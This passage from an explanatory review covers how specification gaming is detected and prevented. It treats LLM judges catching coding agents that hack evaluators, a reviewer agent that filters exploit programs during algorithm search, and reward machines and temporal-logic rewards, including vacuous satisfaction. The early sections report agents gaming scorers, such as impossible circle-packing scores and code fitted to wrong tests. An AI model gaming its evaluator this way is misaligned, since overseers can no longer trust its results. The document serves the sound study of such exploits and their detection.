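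The judge did better because it could see how a solution worked. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors on the ordinary problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. But there were only about a dozen cases of reward hacking to find, too few to rank the better judges. The researchers checked only a sample of the solutions that no method had flagged, so there may be cases that every method missed.

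GPT-5's two misses both involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The agent had written its solution to match the wrong answer, but the judge never saw the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake. To recognise the exploit, the judge would have needed to compare the program with the evaluator, not just read the code.

Contest problems also make a judge's task easier, because the programs are short and the problem statement specifies exactly what the solution should do. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found judges much less reliable on larger software projects. They also compare their results with an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Both judges had a miss rate of 16.7 percent, but METR's raised false alarms in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent in EvilGenie.

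### A reviewer inside the search

A reviewer can also check programs during a search, so that exploits don't become the parents of later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that does this with coding agents that write and improve programs. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper removes rejected programs from the pool of possible parents.

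They tested it on a packing problem in which a program must place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached about 2.635. The table gives the best scores from two runs of each version.

| Model writing the programs | Trial history available to the model | Programs rejected | Best score with reviewer | Best score without reviewer, ignoring scores above 3 |
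|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model produced programs with scores above 10 billion. These are easy to recognise as exploits, because the circles have to fit inside the square. Their total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, can be at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so it can never exceed

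√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran the search without a reviewer and afterwards discarded every score above 3. The best remaining score was at least as good as the best score with a reviewer. Their best scores therefore do not show a benefit from reviewing, although they argue that it helped the stronger model by keeping exploits out of the search. They suggest that reviewing lowered the weaker model's scores because it used part of a fixed budget.

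A cut-off works well here because the exploits were so extreme. It would miss a program that scored 2.7 by overlapping its circles slightly, and that score would look like a major discovery. A reviewer might notice the overlap in the code, and an evaluator that checked the geometry exactly would detect it. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate programs the reviewer rejected or how many subtle exploits it accepted.

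GPT-5.1-Codex-mini was the reviewer in every run that had one, so it checked programs written by a stronger model as well as its own. It rejected none of its own programs. This seems to be because they contained no exploits, rather than because it failed to recognise them, since its programs produced no impossible scores in the runs without a reviewer.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models on one problem. EvilGenie found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less on its problems, though Gabor and colleagues caution that these models may cheat on harder tasks instead.

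### What a proof covers

A computer can also check a program by proving that it has a certain property. Unlike a test, a proof covers every situation that the mathematical model allows, including ones nobody has tried. For a decision tree, the method works like this:

1. Translate each path through the tree into a rule. For example, if the ball is left of a certain point and the paddle is above it, the action is "down".
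2. Write equations that give the next state of the environment for each state and action.
3. State the property that the policy should have, such as "the paddle always returns the ball".
4. Ask an automatic solver to find a starting state and a series of steps that obey the rules and equations but violate the property.

If the solver finds such a series, people can replay and study it as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for that number of steps. Bastani and colleagues used this method to find the fault in their simplified Pong tree, which its perfect test score had not revealed.

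Trees suit this method because each path is a short list of comparisons. In a common kind of neural network, each unit is either active or inactive, so 100 units could in principle have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, though solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one. Researchers verify trees and networks with different software, so it is hard to compare the difficulty fairly using run times.

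To prove that a property holds however long the program runs, a designer can look for an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose the cleaning robot's bin starts empty and has room for five items, and the designer wants to prove that it never overflows.

For `churn`, let d be the number of items on the robot's square and b the number in its bin. At the start, d = 1 and b = 0, so d + b = 1. If the square has an item, `churn` collects it, which lowers d by 1 and raises b by 1. If the square is empty, `churn` drops an item, which does the opposite. The sum d + b is therefore always 1, so the bin never holds more than one item and can't overflow.

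The proof is correct, and `churn` passes. `sweep` fails, because it collects all ten items and the bin overflows at the sixth. A designer who checked only this property would reject the program that cleans and approve the exploit. With `churn`, the robot would also provably never hit a wall, since it never moves.

A designer who thought to require a clean floor at the end could exclude `churn`, but could also have put that requirement in the reward. Proofs are more useful when the designer knows part of what they want. The requirement "never drop an item away from the dock" is easy to state and rules out `churn`, even though it doesn't describe cleaning. The cache-eviction researchers added a requirement of this kind when they made the evaluator check the number of tokens, but they thought of it only after finding the exploit.

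A proof also relies on the equations in step 2. If the bin is large enough and we assume that `item_here` reads true exactly when the square has an item, we can prove that `sweep` leaves the twenty-square room clean. In the room with the glossy tile, the same proof would still be valid, but the robot would spend all 100 steps on its first square.

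## How do reward machines and temporal logic turn a task into a reward, and what can go wrong there?

A designer who can state a requirement precisely enough for a solver to check can also train a policy on it. The requirement may concern a sequence of events, such as "Never drop an item away from the dock". Researchers usually write such requirements as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) or as reward machines, which keep a record of what has happened so far. That record prevents a class of exploits that ordinary rewards allow. But learning algorithms maximise numbers, so the designer has to convert a formula into a reward, and a policy can exploit a mistake in the conversion even when the formula is right.

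### The operators of temporal logic

An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of steps. At each step, the labelling function supplies the propositions that are currently true, such as `dock` when the robot is at its dock. Formulas join propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with four temporal operators:

- X p ("next") means that p is true at the next step.
- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later step.
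- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") means that q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

Only X and U are essential, because F p is short for "true U p" and G p for "not F not p". The operators can also be nested, so G F p means that p is true infinitely often, however long the gaps, and F G p means that p is always true from some step onwards. The rule about dropping items becomes G (drop → dock).

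Many familiar tasks fit this notation. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole as G up, driving a car to the top of a hill as F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there as F G up. Current research uses longer formulas. One comes from Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments:

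(G F blue) ∧ G (blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta)

In one benchmark task, a robot must keep returning to the blue zone, go to green at some point after each visit to blue, and never enter yellow or magenta. The benchmark's default reward is zero because there is no agreed way to reward satisfying a formula, so each research group has to choose its own.

### Rewards with a memory

An ordinary reward depends only on the present step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a finite-state machine that lets the reward depend on earlier events too. In its simple form, a reward machine has these parts:

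- a finite set of states U, and a set of terminal states that end the episode
- a start state u₀
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the machine's current state and the set of propositions that are now true, and gives its next state
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number

In the general form, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function that can depend on the environment's states and the agent's actions.

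Their running example is an office robot that fetches coffee. Suppose a designer pays the robot 1 point for every step it spends collecting coffee and 10 points for delivering it, which ends the episode. The office is five steps from the coffee station, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that collects coffee for ever earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10,

while one that collects once and delivers earns

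1 + 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 6.9.

The best policy never leaves the coffee station. The following reward machine pays for coffee only once:

| Machine state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | The robot collects coffee | Has coffee | 1 |
| No coffee yet | Anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | The robot reaches the office | End | 10 |
| Has coffee | Anything else, including collecting more coffee | Has coffee | 0 |

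Collecting forever is now worth 1, and delivering is still worth 6.9. The designer could also have raised the delivery reward above 15.2, but that threshold depends on the distance to the office. If the office were ten steps away, it would be 25.8. The reward machine makes delivery the better choice at any distance.

Sometimes no choice of reward values works unless the reward can depend on past events. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that should reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. One route always involves a single collision. On the other, the agent gets stuck against a wall for ever with probability 0.3, and otherwise arrives without a collision. The risky route is better, because it succeeds 70 percent of the time and the other never does. But with a discount factor of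 0.8, being stuck for ever carries the same penalty as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 immediate collisions. A 30 percent chance of that is equivalent to 1.5 collisions on average, so the agent prefers the route with one certain collision, and a larger penalty only strengthens the preference. A reward machine that penalizes only the first collision solves the problem, provided the penalty is large enough.

Reward machines therefore fix exploits that arise because a reward without memory repeatedly rewards one achievement or penalizes one failure. The designer still has to decide what the machine should track. In the cleaning room, a machine that rewards the first ten collections and nothing afterwards would not stop `churn`, which collects the same item ten times in 19 steps. `sweep` needs 29 steps to collect ten different items, so discounting would still favour `churn`. The machine has to track which of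 the ten dirty squares it has already rewarded, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Even then, the robot would lose no reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor afterwards.

A finite machine also can't count without limit, so it can't, for example, base a reward on the total number of visits to a room. Researchers have proposed machines with more memory, including those in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which are named after automata that store information on a stack.

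To act well under a reward machine, a policy needs both the environment's state and the machine's state as input. In the same corridor, the robot should turn one way if it has coffee and the other way if it doesn't. The learner therefore treats each pair of an environment state and a machine state as a single state in the product of the environment and the machine. A policy for the product is a kind of finite-state controller, and the designer has already given its modes meaningful names.

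Because the learner can read the reward machine, it can also learn more from each experience. A robot that enters the office without coffee can use that trip to learn what to do once it has some. This speeds up learning, but it would presumably also speed up the discovery of any loophole in the machine.

A correct reward machine can still lead to poor behaviour if the learner breaks it into parts. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate policy for each move between machine states and gives it a bonus for completing that move. The policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee station, even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter, because its bonus depends only on getting the coffee.

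### From a formula to a reward

An LTL formula contains no numbers, so deriving a reward from it takes more work. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts the runs that satisfy the formula and rejects the others.
2. Form the product of the environment and the automaton.
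3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions, so that a high discounted sum or a high long-run average roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Train a policy on the product with a standard algorithm.

The automaton has to accept or reject infinite runs. One common type, the Büchi automaton, has a set of accepting states and accepts a run that visits that set infinitely often.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this works for a formula of the form F G p. If p is `dock`, the robot must eventually reach the dock and stay there for ever. The robot's past behaviour cannot show that it will never leave again, so the agent has to make that judgement. The automaton starts in a waiting state, and the agent has an extra action that amounts to declaring "I am staying from now on" and moves the automaton to its accepting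 state. If the robot then leaves the dock, even once, the automaton moves to a failed state that it can never leave.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has nondeterministic choices only at the start. In the twenty-square cleaning room, the product would have 60 states, one for each combination of a square and one of the three automaton states.

An obvious reward for the third step of the procedure gives 1 point whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. The policy that maximizes this reward may satisfy the formula less often than another policy would, even though the reward appears to match the formula.

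### Errors in translation

Sadigh and colleagues were the first to use LTL as an objective for this kind of learning, in 2014, according to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023). They used Rabin automata, which have a more complicated acceptance rule. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions happen only finitely often and the good ones infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues built a separate reward for each pair, positive for its good transitions and negative for its bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then at least one of these rewards leads to such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough.

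*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample with four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are good, and the opposite corner is bad. The formula requires the agent to settle forever in one of the good cells and never enter the bad one. At each step the agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p, and otherwise to the other cell in its column.

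The agent can easily satisfy the formula by going once, landing in a good cell, and resting there forever. But each good cell belongs to a different Rabin pair, and each reward covers only one pair. If the agent lands in the good cell that its reward doesn't cover, resting earns nothing, so it goes again and may enter the bad cell. The policy that earns the most reward satisfies the formula with probability 1/(2 − p) under one pair and 1/(1 + p) under the other. When p is 1/2, both probabilities are 2/3.

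Later researchers mostly moved to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which avoid the choice between Rabin pairs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still gives this as a reason for using them and describes turning the Rabin condition into a reward as difficult and perhaps impossible.

A reward based on a Büchi automaton can still favor the wrong policy, because the formula requires only that accepting transitions keep occurring forever, while the reward adds them up. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that makes an accepting transition every ten steps with one that makes one at every step but has a 50 percent chance of never making any. The first policy is certain to satisfy the formula, but at 1 point per accepting transition its average reward is 0.1 per step, while the second policy's is 0.5.

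Hahn and colleagues' repair gives a reward only when the run reaches a special final state. Each time the automaton makes an accepting transition, the run moves to this state with a small probability, 1 − ζ. A run that keeps making accepting transitions will eventually reach it, however rare the transitions are, but a run that stops making them may never do so. They proved that if ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises the chance of reaching the final state also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. How close ζ has to be depends on the environment.

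An experiment tested this in an environment with two routes. The first passes through accepting transitions all the way but ends in a place without any, so it violates the formula. The second has none along the way but ends in a place where they continue forever. When ζ was low, the learning algorithm gave the two routes equal value and mixed them, satisfying the formula half the time. Once ζ was high enough, it took the second route every time, which satisfied the formula.

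If the bad route had 20 accepting transitions, for example, an agent on it would collect the reward with probability 1 − ζ²⁰. This is 88 percent when ζ is 0.9, 18 percent when it is 0.99, and 0.2 percent when it is 0.9999. But at 0.9999, an agent on the good route makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, acknowledge that the rewards arrive very late and require long training episodes, and replace the scheme with an equivalent form of discounting.

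### Quick or certain?

Discounting can also favour quick satisfaction over certain satisfaction. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads with certainty to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. The other leads with probability α to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. At 1 point per visit, they are worth

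1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ).

The gamble is worth more whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.53 when γ is 0.9. Raising γ doesn't help, because it lowers the threshold towards 1/2.

Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which multiplies the reward by γ after each accepting visit but not during the steps in between. Every run that satisfies the formula is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), however far apart its accepting visits are. The table compares the two actions when γ is 0.9 and α is 0.6.

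| Action | Chance of satisfying the formula | Value with ordinary discounting | Value with eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain but slower | 100% | 5.3 | 10 |
| Risky but faster | 60% | 6 | 6 |

A run that fails in the end may still make some accepting visits first, and eventual discounting pays for those too. Let O be the average number of such visits in failed runs, under whichever policy has the most. Voloshin and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest value falls short of the best possible chance of satisfying the formula by at most

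2 × ln(1/γ) × O.

If O is 5, this is about 10 percentage points when γ is 0.99 and 1 point when γ is 0.999. The designer usually doesn't know O, because it depends on the environment. Eventual discounting also doesn't reward the agent for finishing sooner, so a robot that reaches its dock next year scores as well as one that gets there today.

### What rewards cannot express

Alur and colleagues proved that, for the simple formula F b, no single reward machine with an ordinary discount factor below 1 works for every possible set of environment probabilities. The same is true of safety formulas such as G b.

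The proof relies on the fact that discounting can make a fast, risky route worth more than a slow, certain one. Suppose a machine gives 1 point for reaching the goal and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One door has a 95% chance of leading to the goal in a single step and otherwise leads to a dead end. The other gives the agent a 2% chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. The risky door is worth 0.86 and the certain one only 0.15. A designer who knew these probabilities could favor the certain door by choosing a γ closer to 1. But for any machine and discount factor, there is an environment where the certain route is so slow that it is worth less than the risky one.

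Eventual discounting avoids this result because it doesn't discount waiting. It is exact for F b, because a run that never reaches b makes no accepting visits, so O is zero.

Another option is to score the agent by its long-run average reward. If a machine gives 1 point at every step after the agent reaches the goal, the certain door averages 1 and the risky one 0.95. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for every reachability and safety formula. It fails for G F b if the machine reads only labels, because an agent that keeps visiting b, but very rarely, earns almost the same average as one that never visits it. They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions would do better.

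*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that a reward needs memory to capture some tasks, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. With an ordinary reward, a car that visits once and a car that never visits have the same long-run average reward, because one step doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A reward machine can track whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once, and give 1 point for each step while the count is one.

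The paper then proves that a suitable machine exists for every LTL formula. The machine rewards the agent only if it eventually settles on a fixed routine, with one action for each state, that satisfies the formula. A more obvious design would reward the agent for being in a region where it could keep satisfying the formula forever, but the agent could stay there without doing what the formula requires. For example, a robot that must keep returning to its charger could collect full reward by standing in the corridor outside.

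In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023), Shao and Kwiatkowska call reward machines strictly less expressive than LTL. This claim seems to conflict with the later proof, but whether it holds depends on whether the rewards are discounted or averaged and on what the machine can read. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) is a more recent study of the averaging approach.

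The 2024 translation makes the objective harder to inspect, however. The designer's formula may be one line long, but the agent maximises the output of a machine built from the formula and the states and actions of a particular environment, so reading the formula alone is not enough to know the reward.

### What learning cannot guarantee

Even if the translation were perfect, learning would still be a problem. Littman and colleagues illustrate this with the formula G g, which requires the agent to stay in a good state forever. In their example, one action keeps the agent in a good state with probability 1 and another does so with probability 0.999999. The first satisfies the formula with certainty and the second is certain to violate it eventually, but an agent could try each a thousand times and see no difference.

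Yang and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. They showed that an algorithm can guarantee it will probably find a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of samples only for formulas that a fixed number of steps can settle, such as "p is true now and at the next step". The limit on samples may depend on the size of the environment but not on its unknown probabilities. No algorithm can give this guarantee for F p, G p or any other formula that may take an unlimited number of steps to settle. Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety formulas.

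The argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In both, the agent nearly always stays where it is. In one environment, the left action leads to the goal with a tiny probability p and the right action leads to a trap with the same probability. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent has seen one of these rare events, it can only guess which environment it is in. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

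log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't tell when it has seen enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms in environments of this kind, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

This is a limit on guarantees and doesn't mean that learning usually fails. Yang and colleagues list several ways around it. A designer can use formulas with deadlines, supply a lower bound on the environment's probabilities, or accept an algorithm that reports how good its policy is but doesn't guarantee a good one.

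Another option is to change what the operators mean, as Littman and colleagues had already done with geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL). Each temporal operator in GLTL has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, so "always g" (G g) becomes "g until the operator expires", and an agent can estimate its probability of satisfying this from a limited number of samples. If the operator expires with probability 0.1 per step and the agent leaves the good state with probability 0.001 per step, the agent satisfies the GLTL formula about 99 percent of the time, but would satisfy G g under ordinary LTL with probability zero.

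GLTL makes learning possible by accepting policies that the original formula rejects. That agent will leave the good state after about 1,000 steps on average, which may be fine for a cleaning robot but not for a reactor. Expiry also makes the agent prefer speed again. If "eventually" expires with probability 0.05 per step, a route that takes 20 steps and always succeeds scores 0.36, while a route that takes 5 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time scores 0.62. Under the usual meaning of "eventually", the route that always succeeds would be the better choice.

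### Checking the policy against the formula

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* describes the rewards derived from LTL as proxies for the true LTL objective. That objective is a formula, so a computer can check whether a policy that maximises the proxy also does well on the formula. In most cases of specification gaming, the true objective isn't written down.

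Shao and Kwiatkowska do this with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a policy satisfies a formula in a known environment. They point out that earlier studies judged policies indirectly, for example by comparing the rewards they earned. Comparing rewards would not have exposed the fault in the four-cell example, because the agent that keeps moving earns the most reward. PRISM would show that this agent satisfies the formula with probability 2/3, when a probability of 1 is possible.

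The calculation needs the environment's true probabilities, which researchers have for a small grid but rarely for a physical robot. It also detects only differences between the reward and the formula, so a policy will pass if it satisfies the formula vacuously, by preventing one of its conditions from arising, or if the labels the formula relies on are wrong.

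## How can a policy satisfy a formula without doing what it was written for?

Some researchers use temporal logic specifically to avoid specification gaming. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) gives this as its reason for describing a robot's mission with formulas. But a policy can make a formula true in ways that its author never wanted. The standard example is the requirement that every request eventually leads to a grant:

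G (request → F grant)

An "if… then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so this formula holds if nobody ever makes a request. Suppose the cleaning robot has to come whenever someone presses its call button. It could satisfy the formula by blocking the corridor that leads to the button, or by visiting the button every ten minutes and ignoring the calls. In both cases, part of the formula has no effect on whether it is true, which is called vacuity.

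### Vacuity in model checking

The idea comes from model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a system's model to see whether a formula holds. The engineer gets a counterexample if the formula fails, but may learn nothing more if it holds. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls this a major practical problem, because a successful check doesn't guarantee that the system meets the intended requirement.

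Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if someone made them stricter. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the idea to more expressive ones. A common version of the test works like this:

1. Pick one part of the formula, such as `grant`.
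2. Replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy.
3. Check the new formula. If it still holds, the part did no work.

Replacing `grant` with "false" gives G (request → F false). Since "false" never becomes true, this is equivalent to G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The robot that blocks the corridor passes this stricter check, so its visits had nothing to do with its success. Replacing `request` with "true" gives G F grant, which identifies the robot that makes its rounds regardless of calls.

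The same problem affects ordinary testing. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers a rule that any request in the first 5 time units must get an acknowledgement within 10. A test run without requests passes but doesn't check whether acknowledgements arrive on time. The paper's remedy is to generate a second formula stating that the triggering condition never occurs. Any run that satisfies this second formula is useless as a test of the first.

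### Building controllers that use the whole formula

Vacuity matters more when a computer builds the system, because the computer can choose the easiest way to satisfy the formula. In reactive synthesis, a program takes a formula and constructs a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Suppose two clients share a printer, each request must eventually lead to a grant, and the clients must never hold grants at the same time. A controller that alternates grants between the clients forever meets these requirements without reading any requests.

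*Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) presents an algorithm that rules out such controllers. The controller must satisfy the formula in every run and, for each stricter version of the formula, have at least one run that violates it. For the first client, the stricter version requires grants to continue forever. The controller must therefore have some run in which they stop, which can only happen if the client stops asking. LTL formulas apply to all of a system's runs and can't express the requirement that a violating run exists, so the algorithm has to handle that requirement separately.

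The researchers tested this by deleting requirements from three complete specifications. In all three cases, after up to four rounds of reducing vacuity, their tool produced a controller that also satisfied the deleted requirements. This suggests that a controller that responds to every part of a formula tends to be closer to what the designer wanted. But three small examples are too few to show how often the method works, and the user still has to decide when the system matches their intent.

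Reducing vacuity can also make a controller worse. For example, a specification may require that a client who requests at every step forever eventually gets a grant. A controller can wait 10 steps to see whether the client pauses, and issue a grant only if it doesn't. One that waits 1,000 steps is less vacuous because more of its runs contain no grant, but no client would want the longer wait. No controller is the least vacuous, since a longer wait is always possible.

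### An audit of learned policies

Model checkers normally apply vacuity tests to a fixed system. Lorenzo Bacchiani, in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applied them to policies that reinforcement learning had produced. The main example is the ice-crossing task FrozenLake. Its formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The map has an optional activation square, where `act` is true, and a reset square. The path that activates and then resets takes eight moves, and so does the path that avoids activation.

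To test the reset clause, Bacchiani replaces `reset` with "false". The clause then becomes G ¬act, and the whole formula requires reaching the goal, avoiding the holes and never activating. The path that avoids activation satisfies this stricter formula and so doesn't depend on the reset, while the other path violates it and needs the reset to satisfy the original formula.

The conditional vacuity score extends this test from single runs to a policy:

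V = 1 − P(the clause did some work, given that the run satisfied the formula)

If 80 of 100 runs satisfy the formula and the reset made no difference in 60 of those, V is 60/80 = 0.75. V excludes runs that violate the formula, because otherwise a policy could improve its V by activating and then failing to reset.

A high score may be due to the map rather than the learner, because some maps offer no way to succeed that involves the clause. Bacchiani computes an environmental floor, the lowest V available to any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. A floor of 1 means the clause is idle under every such policy. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, so the learner could have used the clause without losing any reward.

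The audit also compares each policy with other learned policies whose satisfaction probabilities are within 0.02 of its own and whose task returns differ from its own by at most 5 percent of the possible range. The policy's excess is its V minus the average V of these matches. A positive excess means that the policy leaves the clause idle more often than its matches do on average.

Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. The first was FrozenLake's ordinary task reward, which does not depend on the formula. The second, sparse acceptance, gave a reward once at the end of a run if the formula held. The third, distance shaping, added a reward for getting closer to satisfying the formula.

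| Reward | Average excess | 95% interval | Policies that left the reset idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

Bacchiani reports that 44 of the 50 sparse-acceptance policies had a positive excess. The other two counts follow from the averages if all the successful policies belong to one comparison group. This version of FrozenLake is deterministic, so a finished policy takes the same path every time and its V is either 0 or 1. One policy trained on the task reward did not satisfy the formula and has no score.

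Policies trained without any information about the formula avoided the reset obligation a little more than half the time, so a large part of the avoidance is coincidence. Training with sparse acceptance, a reward based on the formula, raised the rate to 88 percent. This is probably because an exploring agent that happens to activate earns nothing unless it also happens to reset, so the first successful runs tend to be ones without activation.

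The result held when Bacchiani made the rewards ten times larger or smaller, changed the learning rate and used a second learning algorithm. However, this was the only environment in which equally successful policies differed systematically in this way. All the environments were small enough that the learner could store a separate value for each situation and action in a table, and the floor could be computed exactly. In larger environments, researchers could still estimate V from sampled runs but would have to approximate the floor and the set of matched policies.

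In some of the other environments, the clause's role was the same whatever the reward:

| Environment | Clause | What the policies did | Role of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | After a maintenance warning, visit a certain location | Never triggered a warning | Always idle |
| OfficeWorld, hazards | Never enter a decorated square | Took a free route round the decorations | Always idle |
| OfficeWorld, deliveries | Fetch coffee then mail, or mail then coffee | Fetched both | Each order idle in about half the runs |
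| Water tank | After switching modes, stay in the new mode for a while | Switched and stayed, when trained on the formula | Always needed |

The deliveries show that vacuity can be harmless. An agent that fetches the coffee first doesn't need the part of the formula about fetching the mail first, and the designer wrote "or" to give it that choice.

### What a reader could see

Both FrozenLake policies are easy to write as programs. Suppose the map is a five-by-five grid, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The activation square is on the top edge, the reset square is on the right edge, and all the holes are in the interior.

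```
def along_top(obs):
    if obs.column < 4:
        return RIGHT
    return DOWN

def down_left(obs):
    if obs.row < 4:
        return DOWN
    return RIGHT
```

The `along_top` program crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while `down_left` crosses neither. Both reach the goal in eight moves. A reader can predict every move but needs the map to tell which program triggers activation, because neither program contains any reference to activation or resetting.

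The vacuity score for `along_top` is 0, the best possible. But the program contains no rule about resetting and crosses the reset square only because it lies on the program's route. If the square were on the left edge instead, `along_top` would activate and never reset. A low score shows that the clause applied in the runs the audit examined, not that the policy has learned to obey it.

A reader can learn more from a program whose inputs are more meaningful. In the next two programs, `step_towards` gives the next move on a short path that avoids the holes. `reset_owed` comes from the automaton that tracks the formula, and is true from activation until the reset.

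```
def handles_reset(obs):
    if obs.reset_owed:
        return step_towards(RESET)
    return step_towards(GOAL)

def avoids_act(obs):
    return step_towards(GOAL, avoiding=ACT)
```

The code shows that `avoids_act` has no branch for resetting. If someone pushed the agent onto the activation square, `handles_reset` would go and reset, while `avoids_act` would continue to the goal and break the rule. Testing both programs from the usual starting square would not reveal this difference.

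A reader has to know that the reset branch matters, though. On a map where the agent never slips, `avoids_act` doesn't need it, and a programmer who avoids unnecessary code would leave it out. Pruning of the kind that SYMPOL's developers use could even delete a correct reset branch from a policy that avoids activation, which would remove the evidence that the policy would act correctly in an emergency.

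Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that uses the clause when two policies are otherwise equal, and to add tests that force the triggering condition to occur. Such tests are especially practical for programs, because a tester can set `reset_owed` to true and see where the agent goes without waiting for a run in which it becomes true.

### Did the clause affect training?

One could try to measure a clause's influence by weakening it, retraining and comparing the two policies. To weaken the reset clause, we replace `reset` with "true". The clause then requires nothing of the agent after activation, so only the goal and the holes matter.

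Bacchiani proved that this experiment can fail even if the clause did influence training. Suppose every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one, and some policy satisfies the original with certainty. That policy then satisfies the weaker formula with certainty too. Sparse acceptance gives reward only for satisfaction, so the policy receives the maximum reward under both formulas. The same is true of the distance shaping in this study, because its extra reward doesn't change which policies are best.

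In FrozenLake, both paths are therefore optimal under both formulas. If the two training runs end with different paths, the cause may be only the learner's random choices during exploration. If they end with the same path, the clause may still have affected how the learner arrived at it.

Bacchiani then checked how often this kind of experiment has problems in published work. The audit covered 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a system that trains agents on LTL tasks, and 24 tasks for reward machines. These 173 specifications contain 4,526 places where an experimenter could alter a part. In 3,482 of these, the change collided with a change made elsewhere in the same formula, so it could not isolate one part's effect. Another check flagged 1,297 parts as necessary for the whole formula to hold, and the two groups overlap. Only 631 places, or 14 percent, passed this first screening.

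The figures show that deleting a clause and retraining is usually a poor way to find out whether the clause is idle. Because this part of the study involved no agent, the 86 percent is not an estimate of how many published clauses are idle.

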